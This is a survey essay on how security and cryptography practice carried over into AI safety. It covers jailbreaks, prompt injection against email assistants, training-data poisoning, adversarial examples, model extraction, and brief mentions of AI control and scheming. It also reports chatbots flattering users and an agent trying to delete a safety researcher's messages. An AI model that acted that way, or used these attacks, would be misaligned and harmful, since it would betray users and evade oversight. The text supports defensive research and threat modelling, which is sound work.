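# Computer security researchers and adversarial thinking in AI safety

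## What computer security and AI safety each study

Computer security studies how to keep computer systems doing what their owners want while someone is trying to make them fail. Cryptography, its most mathematical branch, covers encryption, digital signatures and other ways of protecting information from people who should not read or change it. AI safety, a younger field, studies how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. Security researchers and cryptographers have joined this work and brought habits they learned against human attackers. Some of these habits fit AI systems well and others badly, largely because security and machine-learning researchers started with different ideas of what counts as a working system.

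### Security engineers and cryptographers

A security engineer starts from the assets, the things worth protecting. In a bank these include the ledger, the cash machines and the messages that move large sums to other banks. The engineer then writes a security policy, a short statement of what must hold, such as that credits and debits balance in every transaction and that two managers approve any transfer above a million dollars. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger. A bank that lets one clerk approve her own transfers therefore has a vulnerability even if its software contains no bugs. An attack is a deliberate attempt to break the policy by exploiting a vulnerability,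 and a defence is anything that removes the vulnerability or makes it harder to exploit.

Attackers respond to defences. When thieves began to collect bank passwords through fake websites, many banks added a second check, a code sent to the customer's phone. Some thieves then posed as the customer in a phone shop and had the customer's number moved to a phone they controlled. The bank's security now depended on a shop it did not run. Partly for this reason, few engineers expect to stop every attack. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), who examined machine-learning systems with millions of users, describe the usual aim of systems security as raising the cost of an attack until it is no longer profitable.

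Engineers also attack their own systems through penetration testing, in which authorised testers try to break into a defined system and report the weaknesses they find. NIST's glossary entry *penetration testing* describes evaluators who mimic real attackers, often with the same tools and on live systems, and who mostly look for combinations of vulnerabilities that together give more access than any one of them would. In *Penetration Testing*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, testers first agree the scope, obtain authorisation and gather intelligence on the target. They then scan it for openings, exploit what they find and record what an intruder could do from there. Finally, they deliver a written report with evidence and recommended fixes. A test that finds nothing shows only that these testers found nothing within that scope.

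Cryptographers design schemes for tasks such as encryption and try to prove that they resist attack, which requires a definition of security. In their widely used textbook, *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, Katz and Lindell define encryption as secure if no adversary can compute any function of the message from its encrypted form. They reach this definition by showing why weaker ones that students propose fail. If the only requirement is that no adversary can find the secret key, a scheme that ignores the key and outputs the message unencrypted passes. If the requirement is that no adversary can recover the whole message, a scheme that reveals 90% of it passes, and in an employment contract that 90% might include the salary. Even a requirement that no adversary can learn any single character allows a scheme that leaks whether the salary is above $100,000.

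Katz and Lindell call a scheme secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". The definition may limit the adversary's computing time or specify whether it can request encryptions of messages it chooses, but it does not restrict the adversary's strategy. The resulting guarantee covers only attacks that the definition allows for. For example, some manufacturers put encryption schemes with sound security proofs on smart cards, and attackers found that they could work out the key by monitoring the card's power use, which the definition had left out.

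### AI safety and alignment

Much current work in AI safety concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026), a working draft by an internet-security engineer, explains how developers build one. A model is a large set of numbers called weights. Training first adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text, then adjusts them further using a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developers want. Developers do not write the rules that the finished model follows, as programmers do for ordinary software. They cannot reliably predict what the model will do with a new input, even one very similar to a training input, and the same prompt can produce different answers on different tries.

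AI safety researchers study the harm that can follow from this. Rescorla classes cases in which nobody involved is malicious as safety problems. Microsoft's Sydney chatbot generated declarations of love for a newspaper reporter, and other chatbots have excessively flattered users or reinforced their delusions. The same kind of error has larger effects in an agent, a model connected to software tools that let it act, because the faulty output is a command. One agent tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who works on safety and alignment. The most extreme example is an old thought experiment in which a superintelligent system, given a careless instruction, turns the world's resources into paperclips.

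Alignment is the part of this work that aims to get an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Much of it is further training toward the wanted behaviour. Rescorla considers the results so far limited and notes that a correction can overshoot, as when an attempt to make the chatbot Grok less "woke" ended with Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Developers and users can want opposite things. For example, a user may ask for working malware from a model whose developer has trained it to refuse. Alignment researchers also worry about whether a model that behaves well under examination will continue to do so afterwards, which is harder to test.

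Rescorla's division, in which safety covers innocent failures and security covers malicious ones, is conventional but not universal, and the two names remain in dispute. Some cases are borderline. For example, a user whose harmless request is refused may try again with a sob story about losing his job, manipulating the system without realizing that he is crossing a limit.

### Average-case and worst-case success

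In the usual machine learning experiment, researchers train a model on part of their data and count how often it is right on the rest, the held-out data, which it has never seen. When many groups use the same held-out data to compare their models, they have a benchmark. Evtimov and colleagues write that researchers came to consider a problem solved once some model scored well enough on a benchmark. They also credit shared tasks and benchmarks with driving some of the field's most important advances by making progress comparable.

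A benchmark score is an average that estimates the probability that the model is right on an input drawn at random from the distribution the researchers sampled. Security engineers and cryptographers ask whether the model is right on every input that an adversary can submit, including the most damaging one. A model with a very high benchmark score can still fail on inputs that an adversary chooses.

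Suppose a spam filter sorts 99% of held-out messages correctly and errs as often on spam as on ordinary mail. Of every 1,000 spam messages, about ten reach the inbox. A spammer can open an account behind the same filter and send himself variants of his message to see which arrive. If each variant has an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 variants give him a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give him a chance above 99%. If he then sends a successful variant to a million people, the filter stops almost none of the copies. The 99% figure was accurate for the mail the researchers sampled, but it doesn't apply to the mail the spammer now sends.

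Bruce Schneier (2001), in his foreword to Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering*, distinguished reliable software from secure software. Reliable software has to work despite random faults, on what he called Murphy's computer, while secure software has to work against an intelligent opponent who repeatedly causes the worst fault at the worst moment. He described the second task with a phrase that Anderson had coined with Roger Needham, "programming Satan's computer".

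The average is still useful for a program that sorts holiday photographs, where nobody gains from an error and 99% means roughly what it appears to mean. The spam example also depends on the spammer being able to find the other 1% at will. If every trial cost him money, he might not bother searching. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt, even with thorough knowledge of the software and the model, and they suggest that systems stop answering after several wrong inputs. A filter with that rule would have the same benchmark score but be a good deal harder to beat.

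Machine-learning researchers have also tried to include attackers in their benchmarks. Robust accuracy is the share of test items that a model still gets right after an attacker has altered them within a set limit. Evtimov and colleagues object that this measure fixes the attacker's abilities in advance. One attack they cite projected false images of stop signs and lane markings onto a road, rather than slightly altering something already there, and made an autonomous vehicle stop or veer out of its lane.

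### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. The NIST taxonomy of the subject, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), excludes flaws that appear without an adversary, such as inaccuracy, so it leaves out much of what Rescorla calls safety. The attacks that come up most often in AI safety have standard names.

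An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Researchers have 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier labeled a rifle, and designed glasses that fool face recognition.

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. Some jailbreaks take little technical skill. Rescorla cites a 2026 experiment that got past the refusals of a variety of models by rewriting forbidden requests as poems.

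A prompt injection is text planted in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act for whoever planted it instead of the user. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and use "direct" for text that the user types. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the adversary. Prompt injection is possible because the user's instructions and the document reach the model as a single stream of text, and the markers that developers place between them do not reliably keep them apart. In 2025 a researcher found 18 papers on a preprint site that contained hidden instructions demanding a positive review, though it is unclear whether the instructions worked on any reviewer's model.

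### What moved from security into AI safety

- Threat models, which state the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and what the defence promises against it.
- Testing against adaptive attackers, who design their attack with knowledge of the defence. NIST has announced a proof that no fixed set of guardrails on an AI system is robust against every adaptive prompt.
- Formal definitions of the cryptographer's kind, and the proofs that they make possible. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reported one such result, a mathematical argument that systems protected by filters, as chatbots are, can never be completely safe.
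- Red teaming, or playing the adversary to find weaknesses. In the glossary of Vassilev and colleagues the term already covers a search for any undesirable behaviour, whether or not an attacker would want it.
- Disclosure norms, under which the finder of a flaw first tells the party that can fix it, and tells the public after an agreed period.
- A general attitude of suspicion toward any system that appears to work, which security people call the security mindset.

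## How security researchers and cryptographers came to work on AI safety

People from several backgrounds brought these habits into AI safety. Some had studied attacks on machine-learning systems since the first spam filters that learned from data. Others were theoretical cryptographers, or had security jobs protecting networks and data. The academics' moves are easy to date from their papers and dissertations, but the evidence on practitioners is mostly job descriptions and the opinions of career advisers.

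### Spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers

In the early 2000s, spam filters learned from examples which words were typical of spam. Spammers responded by misspelling those words and adding others common in ordinary mail. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated this contest as a two-player game. Standard methods assumed that the data did not depend on what the analyst did, but spammers wrote their messages to get past the filter.

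They studied naive Bayes, a simple method that scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in ordinary mail. The filter adds up the scores and blocks a message if the total passes a threshold. Each change the spammer makes to the message lowers the total but also costs him money, since a garbled advertisement sells less. His best move is to make the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, provided they cost him less than he gains when the message gets through.

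Suppose a message scores 3 points over a spam filter's threshold. Misspelling one word removes 2 points at a cost of 1, adding a harmless phrase removes 1.5 points at a cost of 1, and deleting the product's name removes 4 points at a cost of 5. The spammer misspells the word and adds the phrase, at a total cost of 2. If getting through is worth only 1.5 to him, he doesn't change the message. Dalvi and colleagues worked out the best filter against a spammer who plays this way, and in their experiments it could greatly outperform one trained in the standard way. They assumed that each side knew the other's costs and that the spammer knew every score in the filter. They also looked mainly at a single move by each player, whereas real spammers keep adapting.

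Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge of a spam filter. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and he learns more by submitting further messages and seeing which get through. He only needs a message that gets through and stays close to the one he wanted to send, so he doesn't have to reconstruct the filter. Lowd and Meek proved that he can find such a message with a practical number of queries if the filter is linear, as naive Bayes filters are. If the filter checks only whether each word is present, he needs at most twice as many changes as the best possible disguise. This holds even though working out which words affect the filter's decisions can be computationally intractable. They defended helping spammers in this way by arguing that the flaws in current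 filters have to be found before anyone can fix them.

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, widened the question to learning systems in general. They distinguished attackers who tamper with the training data from those who only probe the finished system, and attackers who want a malicious item let through from those who want to cause so many errors that the owner turns the system off. They assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, which they described as standard security practice.

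The Berkeley researchers soon had a working example of tampering. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) reported that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make a filter called SpamBayes useless. The attacker sends emails containing a very large number of ordinary words. When the filter trains on them, it learns to treat those words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail, so the user is likely to disable it. A 2011 paper by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, explained this attack and others, and still called the subject an emerging field. Three of its authors had worked on the 2006 paper. The 2011 paper grew out of a talk at AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security.

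Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers, which combine features in more complicated ways, would be harder to fool. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes how that hope failed. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector for malicious PDF files and found that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files. Biggio and Roli point out that the strategy suited linear detectors. Biggio and colleagues designed an attack that evaded nonlinear detectors, including neural networks, by using the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input most alters the classifier's output. Šrndić and Laskov later used this attack to show that PDF detectors of the kind they had thought robust were vulnerable.

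Szegedy and colleagues made a parallel discovery in image classifiers, though they were not working on security. They wanted to see what deep neural networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. They expected to have to change the background or the shape of the object, but changes almost invisible to the human eye were enough. Their 2014 paper attracted great interest, and Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on countermeasures and related questions in the two years before their own paper. They complained that many newcomers dated the field from 2014 and rediscovered what earlier researchers already knew. Biggio has a stake in dating the field earlier because he helped develop the gradient attack, but the spam papers came out a decade before the 2014 paper.

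### Nicholas Carlini and the move to language models

The early work aimed to protect computer systems from spammers and intruders. Nicholas Carlini's career shows how the same methods came to be used in alignment. He earned his bachelor's degree at Berkeley in 2013 and stayed there for his doctorate. The computer security researcher David Wagner chaired the committee for his thesis, *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses* (2018), and Dawn Song, a prominent AI security researcher, was a member. Carlini then joined Google Brain, which later merged into Google DeepMind.

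Most of Carlini's research consists of attacks. According to his website, he, Wagner and Anish Athalye found in 2018 that most of the defences against adversarial examples presented at a leading machine-learning conference that year did not work. He also studied older security questions in larger systems. The Berkeley group had corrupted the training data of a spam filter, and Carlini and his colleagues bought expired web domains that popular image datasets still linked to, which gave them control of 0.01% of each dataset. At a cryptography conference in 2020 he presented a way to copy a neural network almost exactly by querying it. A year later he and his co-authors recovered hundreds of training items, some of them personal information, from the language model GPT-2.

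In 2023, when users were already jailbreaking chatbots with invented stories, Carlini and ten colleagues turned to alignment. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2023), they examined whether models trained to refuse harmful requests would still refuse when given the worst input an adversary could construct. They tried two existing automated attacks on three models, letting each attack alter up to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the altered text came after the question, the stronger attack made GPT-2, which had no alignment training, produce toxic text in 84% of trials. The same attack succeeded in 8% of trials on Vicuna, which had training meant to prevent such output.

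The low success rate of automated attacks on Vicuna was not evidence that training had made it robust. Carlini and colleagues tried the same attacks on test cases where brute-force search had guaranteed that a successful attack existed, and the attacks failed to find it. Models that also accept images were easier to attack, and altered images made them produce harmful text. The researchers conjectured that better text attacks would do the same to text-only models.

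The spam filters attacked in earlier papers had clearly failed when spam reached the inbox, but someone has to decide what counts as harmful output from a chatbot. Carlini and colleagues checked for words on a list of toxic terms and admitted that this definition was extremely simple. Their purpose also differed from that of the spam papers. They wrote that, for the most part, they had no particular practical adversary in mind. They used attacks to measure the model's worst-case behaviour, much as engineers might test a self-driving car in hostile conditions that they do not expect anyone to create. Some alignment researchers believe that a misaligned advanced model could threaten human existence. If they are right, Carlini and colleagues noted, an attack that succeeded even once would be devastating.

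Carlini made the connection to AI safety explicit in the slides for a talk that year, *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?* He quoted a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and asked whether adversarial techniques could test alignment. He also presented a stronger text attack. Inputs that he and his colleagues had found by attacking Vicuna also worked on commercial chatbots. He concluded that aligned language models were not adversarially aligned.

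Nicholas Carlini left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025, planning to stay for a year. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he wrote that DeepMind's leadership had made it harder to publish security research. He had also considered a university post and starting a security nonprofit, which had drawn interest from several potential funders. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of large models before their release. His move did not depend on the short timelines that motivate some people in AI safety, since he did not expect artificial general intelligence within two or three years, although he allowed for a wide margin of error.

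Carlini seems to have stayed at Anthropic longer than planned. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, noted reports that Carlini was among the Anthropic staff meeting the US Commerce Department during a dispute over the company's models. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as a mentor from Anthropic whose subjects include control (safeguards that should hold even if a model is misaligned) and scheming (a model hiding its aims). His case is unusual because he has several prize-winning papers and a choice of employers. He acknowledged that Anthropic had given him special treatment and did not know whether others could get the same assurances.

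### Theoretical cryptographers

Boaz Barak had a long career in theoretical computer science before he worked on AI safety. He took his doctorate at the Weizmann Institute, held a tenured post at Princeton and worked for Microsoft Research before he became a professor at Harvard. According to the Wikipedia article *Boaz Barak*, the Association for Computing Machinery named him a fellow in 2022 for work in cryptography and computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem requires. He joined OpenAI's alignment team in January 2024, according to the same article. In autumn 2025 he began to divide his time between OpenAI and Harvard, where he teaches a course on AI alignment and safety.

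Few of Barak's recent posts about AI concern cryptography. His subjects include the economics of AI and the constitution Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models. OpenAI evidently found a cryptographer useful for alignment research, but the research itself may not have used cryptography.

Scott Aaronson works mainly on computational complexity, a field that overlaps heavily with cryptography. In 2022 he announced in a blog post titled *OpenAI!* that he would take a year's leave from the University of Texas at Austin to work at OpenAI on the theoretical foundations of AI safety. He admitted that he did not know what complexity theory could contribute to getting an AI system to do what people want.

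Both men are prominent academics, and their careers alone don't show how many other cryptographers have followed them. Cryptographers can also contribute to AI safety without joining an AI company, for example by proving theorems like the one on chatbot filters that Quanta Magazine reported on.

### Security staff at companies and institutes

The most detailed account of how security practitioners move into AI safety is *AI security*, a 2026 guide from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social impact. The guide covers three main kinds of work. Security staff at AI companies protect models, above all their weights, from theft, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without its safeguards. They also guard the training data against tampering and look for ways to jailbreak the model before outsiders do.

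Others work on containing the company's own AI systems in case they are misaligned. A misaligned system could behave like a hostile employee, with access to more of the company's internal systems than any one person has. The advisers name two nonprofits, Redwood Research and Palisade Research, and the UK government's AI Security Institute among the employers. Their remaining category is verification, in which engineers design ways to check that companies and governments keep to agreements on AI. An agreement to limit training, for instance, would require a way to track the specialised chips used for it. This work draws on cryptography and hardware security.

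80,000 Hours describes these jobs but doesn't follow anyone from a conventional security career into one. The example of Rescorla, the internet-security engineer whose draft on AI safety appeared earlier, shows that practitioners have joined the debate, but not that they have taken jobs in the field. Willison names two people in related jobs at Anthropic, neither of whom came from an obvious security job. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's newest models for dangerous abilities, was previously a special adviser to the British prime minister. Dave Orr, the head of safeguards, was previously a director of engineering at Google DeepMind. Two cases are limited evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that security professionals run the security work at AI companies.

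### Shortage, hiring and what newcomers need

80,000 Hours considers people with security experience scarce in AI safety. According to its guide, even the leading AI companies have relatively few people who combine security skills with AI expertise, and the field as a whole has far more junior than senior staff. The advisers see the greatest need in infrastructure security, hardware and verification, and for the few people who know both security and modern machine learning in depth. They say experienced professionals can start applying immediately, without further training.

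The guide does not count vacancies or applicants, or report how long posts stay open. It says that leading AI companies pay a lot and that even nonprofits and small firms can match other security salaries. A shortage could explain those salaries, but so could generous funding. The organisation also wants people to make this move and offers to advise them on it. Its judgement is not a measurement, but it deserves some weight because it is based on what the organisation calls an in-depth investigation.

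The evidence from job postings in 2026 is weaker still. The operator of one job-listing site read the career pages of AI companies, think tanks and research organisations over a few months and concluded that hiring was growing very fast for model evaluation, red teaming and preparedness (assessing severe risks before release). Employers seemed to be replacing the general title of AI safety engineer with narrower ones, some of them close to security engineering. The operator published no totals, did not explain how the postings were sampled and was advertising the site. The operator also admitted to having trouble classifying borderline roles, which seriously weakens a finding that depends on how roles are classified. Even a reliable count of red-teaming vacancies would not show how many of the people hired had worked in security.

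According to 80,000 Hours, security professionals who move into AI need a basic grasp of how developers build and train AI systems, which its advisers think they can learn alone or on the job. Moving from AI to security takes longer, because the habit of looking for weaknesses comes with practice. This advice is for people entering security roles, and a newcomer who wants to do research like Carlini's needs much more machine learning.

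Newcomers also have to get used to working with little supervision, because many AI safety organisations are small and have few people who can judge security work. Some of what a newcomer builds may never get much use, and the field changes quickly enough to make it obsolete. The advisers add that some leaders in AI safety do not realise when their ideas overlap with existing security work, so an experienced colleague can keep them from reinventing it.

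The guide recommends mostly conventional security experience, including red teaming, threat modelling, cryptography and protecting networks and hardware. It is also useful to know how foreign governments conduct espionage, since some may try to steal model weights, and to be able to obtain a security clearance. The advisers also value management and research experience, because there are many junior staff to direct and few settled methods to follow. These are the advisers' views of what employers want, and they cite no survey of employers or record of which applicants got the jobs.

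## Threat models in machine learning and AI safety papers

A threat model states an adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and what a defence guarantees against that adversary. Security engineers usually write one before choosing defences. According to Evtimov and colleagues, engineers ask who might want to abuse a system, what those people can do, how they might do it and how serious the result would be. Engineers use the answers to decide where to focus their effort. Researchers who publish defences for machine-learning systems also have reason to write a threat model, because nobody can test their claims without one.

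*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) concludes that a defence without a threat model is often either impossible or trivial to falsify. Suppose researchers claim only that their image classifier is robust. If a critic fools it with a sticker, they can reply that they never meant stickers, and they can dismiss any other attack the same way. If they meant robust against anything, an attacker can refute them by breaking into their computer and overwriting the model's weights. The paper is a guide to writing and reviewing defence papers. Other researchers had quickly shown most earlier defence papers to be wrong.

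The guide calls for a threat model even when nobody expects a real attack, such as when researchers use attacks only to look for rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but a deliberate search may find it. That search also needs limits, or the searcher could cause a failure by damaging the system.

### Goals, capabilities and knowledge

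Carlini and colleagues describe the adversary in three parts. One is the attacker's goal, which defines success. An attacker may accept any mistake or need a particular one. A malware author, for example, wants a detector to classify a malicious program as harmless and gains nothing when it flags a harmless program as malicious.

The attacker's capabilities are the changes the attacker can make. In most research on adversarial examples, the attacker can change an ordinary input x into any input x′ for which D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures the distance between the two inputs and ε (epsilon) is the largest distance allowed. The attack succeeds if the model gets x′ wrong. Researchers assume that such a small change leaves the correct answer the same, so a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat.

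The limit depends heavily on the choice of D. Take a black-and-white picture with 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. A common measure, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change to any one pixel. If ε is 8, the attacker can change all 10,000 pixels by up to 8 each, so a pixel of brightness 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, but he cannot turn a single black pixel white. The ℓ0 norm instead counts how many pixels have changed, so the distance is only 1 for the whitened pixel and 10,000 for the faint change across the whole picture.

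An attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the threat model that the defence's designers stated. If they claimed robustness to ℓ∞ changes of up to 8, fooling the model by turning one pixel white does not break the defence. Carlini and colleagues still consider such a result useful, because it suggests that the defence may have little practical value. If an attack within the limit pushes the model's accuracy below the figure the designers claimed, their claim is false, even if the attack looks artificial. An exact limit also lets researchers define the model's worst-case loss, which is its error on the most damaging permitted input, although they can usually only estimate it.

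The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, which includes the model's weights and everything else about it, to black-box access, which includes only its outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further divides black-box attackers into those who see the score the model gives to each possible answer, which they can use to judge whether a failed attempt came close, and those who see only the final text.

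Carlini and colleagues tell designers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, whatever access the attacker has. Security engineers call this Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything except the key. Designs tend to leak, and a stolen key is far easier to replace than a whole design.

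Designers of machine-learning defences can also keep secrets, but Carlini and colleagues require that the owner can easily replace the secret and that an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random number added to every output fails the second, because an attacker who knows what the output should have been can find the number by subtraction.

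Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker has a great deal of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how long it takes to break. They accept that real systems can rely on attacks requiring too much computation, as encryption does, but they don't consider a defence secure in this sense if a cluster of processors can defeat it in 24 hours.

### A threat model for an email assistant

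Imagine an assistant, built on a language model, that reads a user's email, summarises it and sends messages when the user asks. Anyone can email the user, so anyone can attempt a prompt injection. A designer who claims that the assistant resists such attacks might write this threat model:

- Adversary: an outsider who can send email to the user. The user and the developer are honest.
- Goal: to make the assistant send a message that the user did not ask for, or to change the recipient or content of one that the user did ask for.
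- Capabilities: the adversary can send any number of emails with any text. He cannot change the user's request, the developer's instructions, the model's weights or the software that sends mail.
- Knowledge: the adversary knows which model the assistant uses and how the defence works. He does not know the random strings that the assistant generates for each request to mark where an email begins and ends.
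- Guarantee: the assistant never does what the adversary wants, and it still completes at least 95% of ordinary requests.

Recent papers contain most of these elements. *PlanGuard* (2026) separates attacks that make an agent use an unrelated tool, such as sending mail when the user wanted a summary, from attacks that alter the details of an action the user requested. *ASPI* (2026) rules out changes to the developer's instructions, the tools and the weights. Without the 95% condition, an assistant that never sends anything would pass. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise defines the defender's goal as blocking the attack while completing as much of the user's task as possible.

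A single email refutes the guarantee if it comes from an outsider, reaches the model during a genuine request and causes the assistant to send a message the user did not ask for. A test in which the assistant completed only 90% of ordinary requests would also refute it. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who steals the user's password or a user who manipulates his own assistant. It also does not cover an email that causes the assistant to give a false summary, though that could do serious harm. To cover false summaries, a designer has to add them to the adversary's goals and test for them.

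*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest with a very similar threat model, run by researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts against a simulated email assistant. In one task, the user asked for a summary of ten recent emails, one of them from the attacker. In the hardest task, the attacker had to make the assistant send out a profit forecast from another email. An attempt succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the attacker's email, the defences failed to detect it and the assistant sent exactly the required message. The organisers explained how each defence worked, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle, but withheld the developer's instructions, the exact markers around emails and the name of the sending tool.

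The participants wrote 208,095 different attack texts. About 29,000 made the assistant send the message, and about 3,000 of those (roughly 1.4% of all the texts) also got past the defences. Each of these 3,000 texts would disprove a guarantee that the defence it got past stops every attack, even though the average success rate looks low.

Few designers could honestly promise that an attack will never succeed, but they could promise that an attacker will need at least a certain number of attempts. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that attackers needed five to six times as many attempts against a defence that used a language model to judge emails as against ordinary text classifiers. Such a promise is still falsifiable, since an attack that needs fewer attempts would refute it.

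Researchers who study the same scenario often assume different attackers. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) cites Kerckhoffs's principle and gives the attacker full knowledge of the agent's design, including its prompt templates. It treats knowledge of the particular target, such as what else is in the user's inbox, separately. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026), which also concerns an email assistant, gives the attacker only public information and inferences from it. A low success rate for the less informed attacker doesn't show that the defence would hold against the better informed one.

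A new feature can also make a threat model out of date. The agents in *ASPI* ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, and the attacker can insert text into the answer. The agent may be more likely to follow that text because it is waiting for the answer and associates it with the user. If the designer of the email assistant added clarifying questions, the old guarantee would not cover attacks through the answers.

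### How well research attackers match real ones

A precise threat model can still describe an attacker who doesn't exist. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make their changes invisible to people. They found no compelling example, although well over fifty recent papers had studied attackers limited to small changes.

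Many papers imagined an attacker who alters a stop sign slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. In their best-known example, Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that someone who wants to cause a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works reliably and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture as much as he likes, because his viewers want him to evade the copyright filter. A malware author can rewrite the whole program as long as it still does its damage. These attackers all have limits, but they don't need to make their changes hard to notice.

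Gilmer and colleagues described an attacker who submits unmodified inputs until the model makes a mistake. Many defences against small changes to inputs made models less accurate on unmodified ones, and so more vulnerable to this attacker. The strongest defence then available for images of handwritten digits had withstood many attempts to break it with changes within its stated size limit. It failed every time when Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background and left the digit readable.

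Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of the argument and set out his view in the paper. He thought a model's security depends less on how many mistakes it makes than on how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. Some small changes cause errors very predictably, so an attacker can exploit them even if the affected inputs are a negligible share of all possible inputs. He also defended work on small changes as basic research.

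Goodfellow also co-wrote the guide by Carlini and colleagues, who accept that the small-change attacker is highly limited and does not match real threats well. They defend studying this attacker because a model that fails against this one will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker, who can usually make small changes too. This is a good reason to test a model against small changes, but passing is weak evidence of security, as the experiment with the digits showed. A defence that passes but makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs could even leave its owner worse off.

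Evidence from industry supports much of what Gilmer and colleagues said. Evtimov and colleagues found that, in the deployed systems they examined, simpler attacks were more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to stop. Many of the weaknesses came from the way ordinary program code combined the outputs of several models, so a threat model for a single model would have missed them. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who could not identify any real attacker who computed gradients. But victims may not know how an attacker chose the inputs, so gradient attacks could have gone unnoticed.

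Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, measured the mismatch with a survey. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked with AI in industry answered questions about who outside their company could reach their models and data. The researchers compared the answers with the assumptions behind six much-studied attacks. The conditions for all six existed somewhere in the sample, but researchers had often been too generous to the attacker:

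| What the attacker needs | Typical research assumption | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the model, plus the ability to submit inputs | Common in work on adversarial examples | 4.1% allowed it |
| The ability to submit inputs, without access to the model | Usually 100 to 1,000 queries | 34.6% allowed some queries, but only 4.8% set a limit in that range |
| Control of part of the training data | 10% to 30% of the data in 13 of 16 papers | Fewer than 10.7% took that share from public sources |

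Most companies that allowed queries permitted either fewer than 100 or an unlimited number. The mismatch is less serious than the table suggests, because an attack that needs 100 queries also works on systems with no limit, so it would work on about 29% of the systems. Grosse and colleagues also found that 48.1% of respondents adapted models from third parties, so an attacker could tamper with the original model without access to the company's own data.

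The researchers relied on self-reports from practitioners, whom they recruited partly through personal contacts, and received complete answers from only 201 people. They excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so their figures apply mainly to companies that built or adapted their own models and are of little use for assessing a chatbot that millions of people can query.

The finding that only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders full access does not conflict with Kerckhoffs's principle. Designers assume that the attacker knows the defence because they cannot count on keeping it secret, even if few attackers ever learn the details. By contrast, the share of training data that an outsider can change depends on a company's operations, and researchers can get it wrong. If they set it too high, they may reject a cheap defence that would have been good enough.

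### The almost unbounded attacker of language models

Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to drop the artificial limit on visible changes, and research on language models has largely done so. Rando, Zhang and colleagues write in their 2026 position paper, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, that researchers "almost always" let the attacker try any input.

They trace this to what developers want to prevent. An image classifier should give different answers to different pictures, so an attacker who replaces a cat with a dog has not exposed a flaw. The limit on changes to the picture ensured that the right answer stayed the same. A chatbot should not explain how to build a bomb whatever the user types, so there is no original input for the attacker to stay close to. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model or delete parts of it. In older work on image classifiers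 that would have been pointless, because anyone who can retrain a classifier can make it fail.

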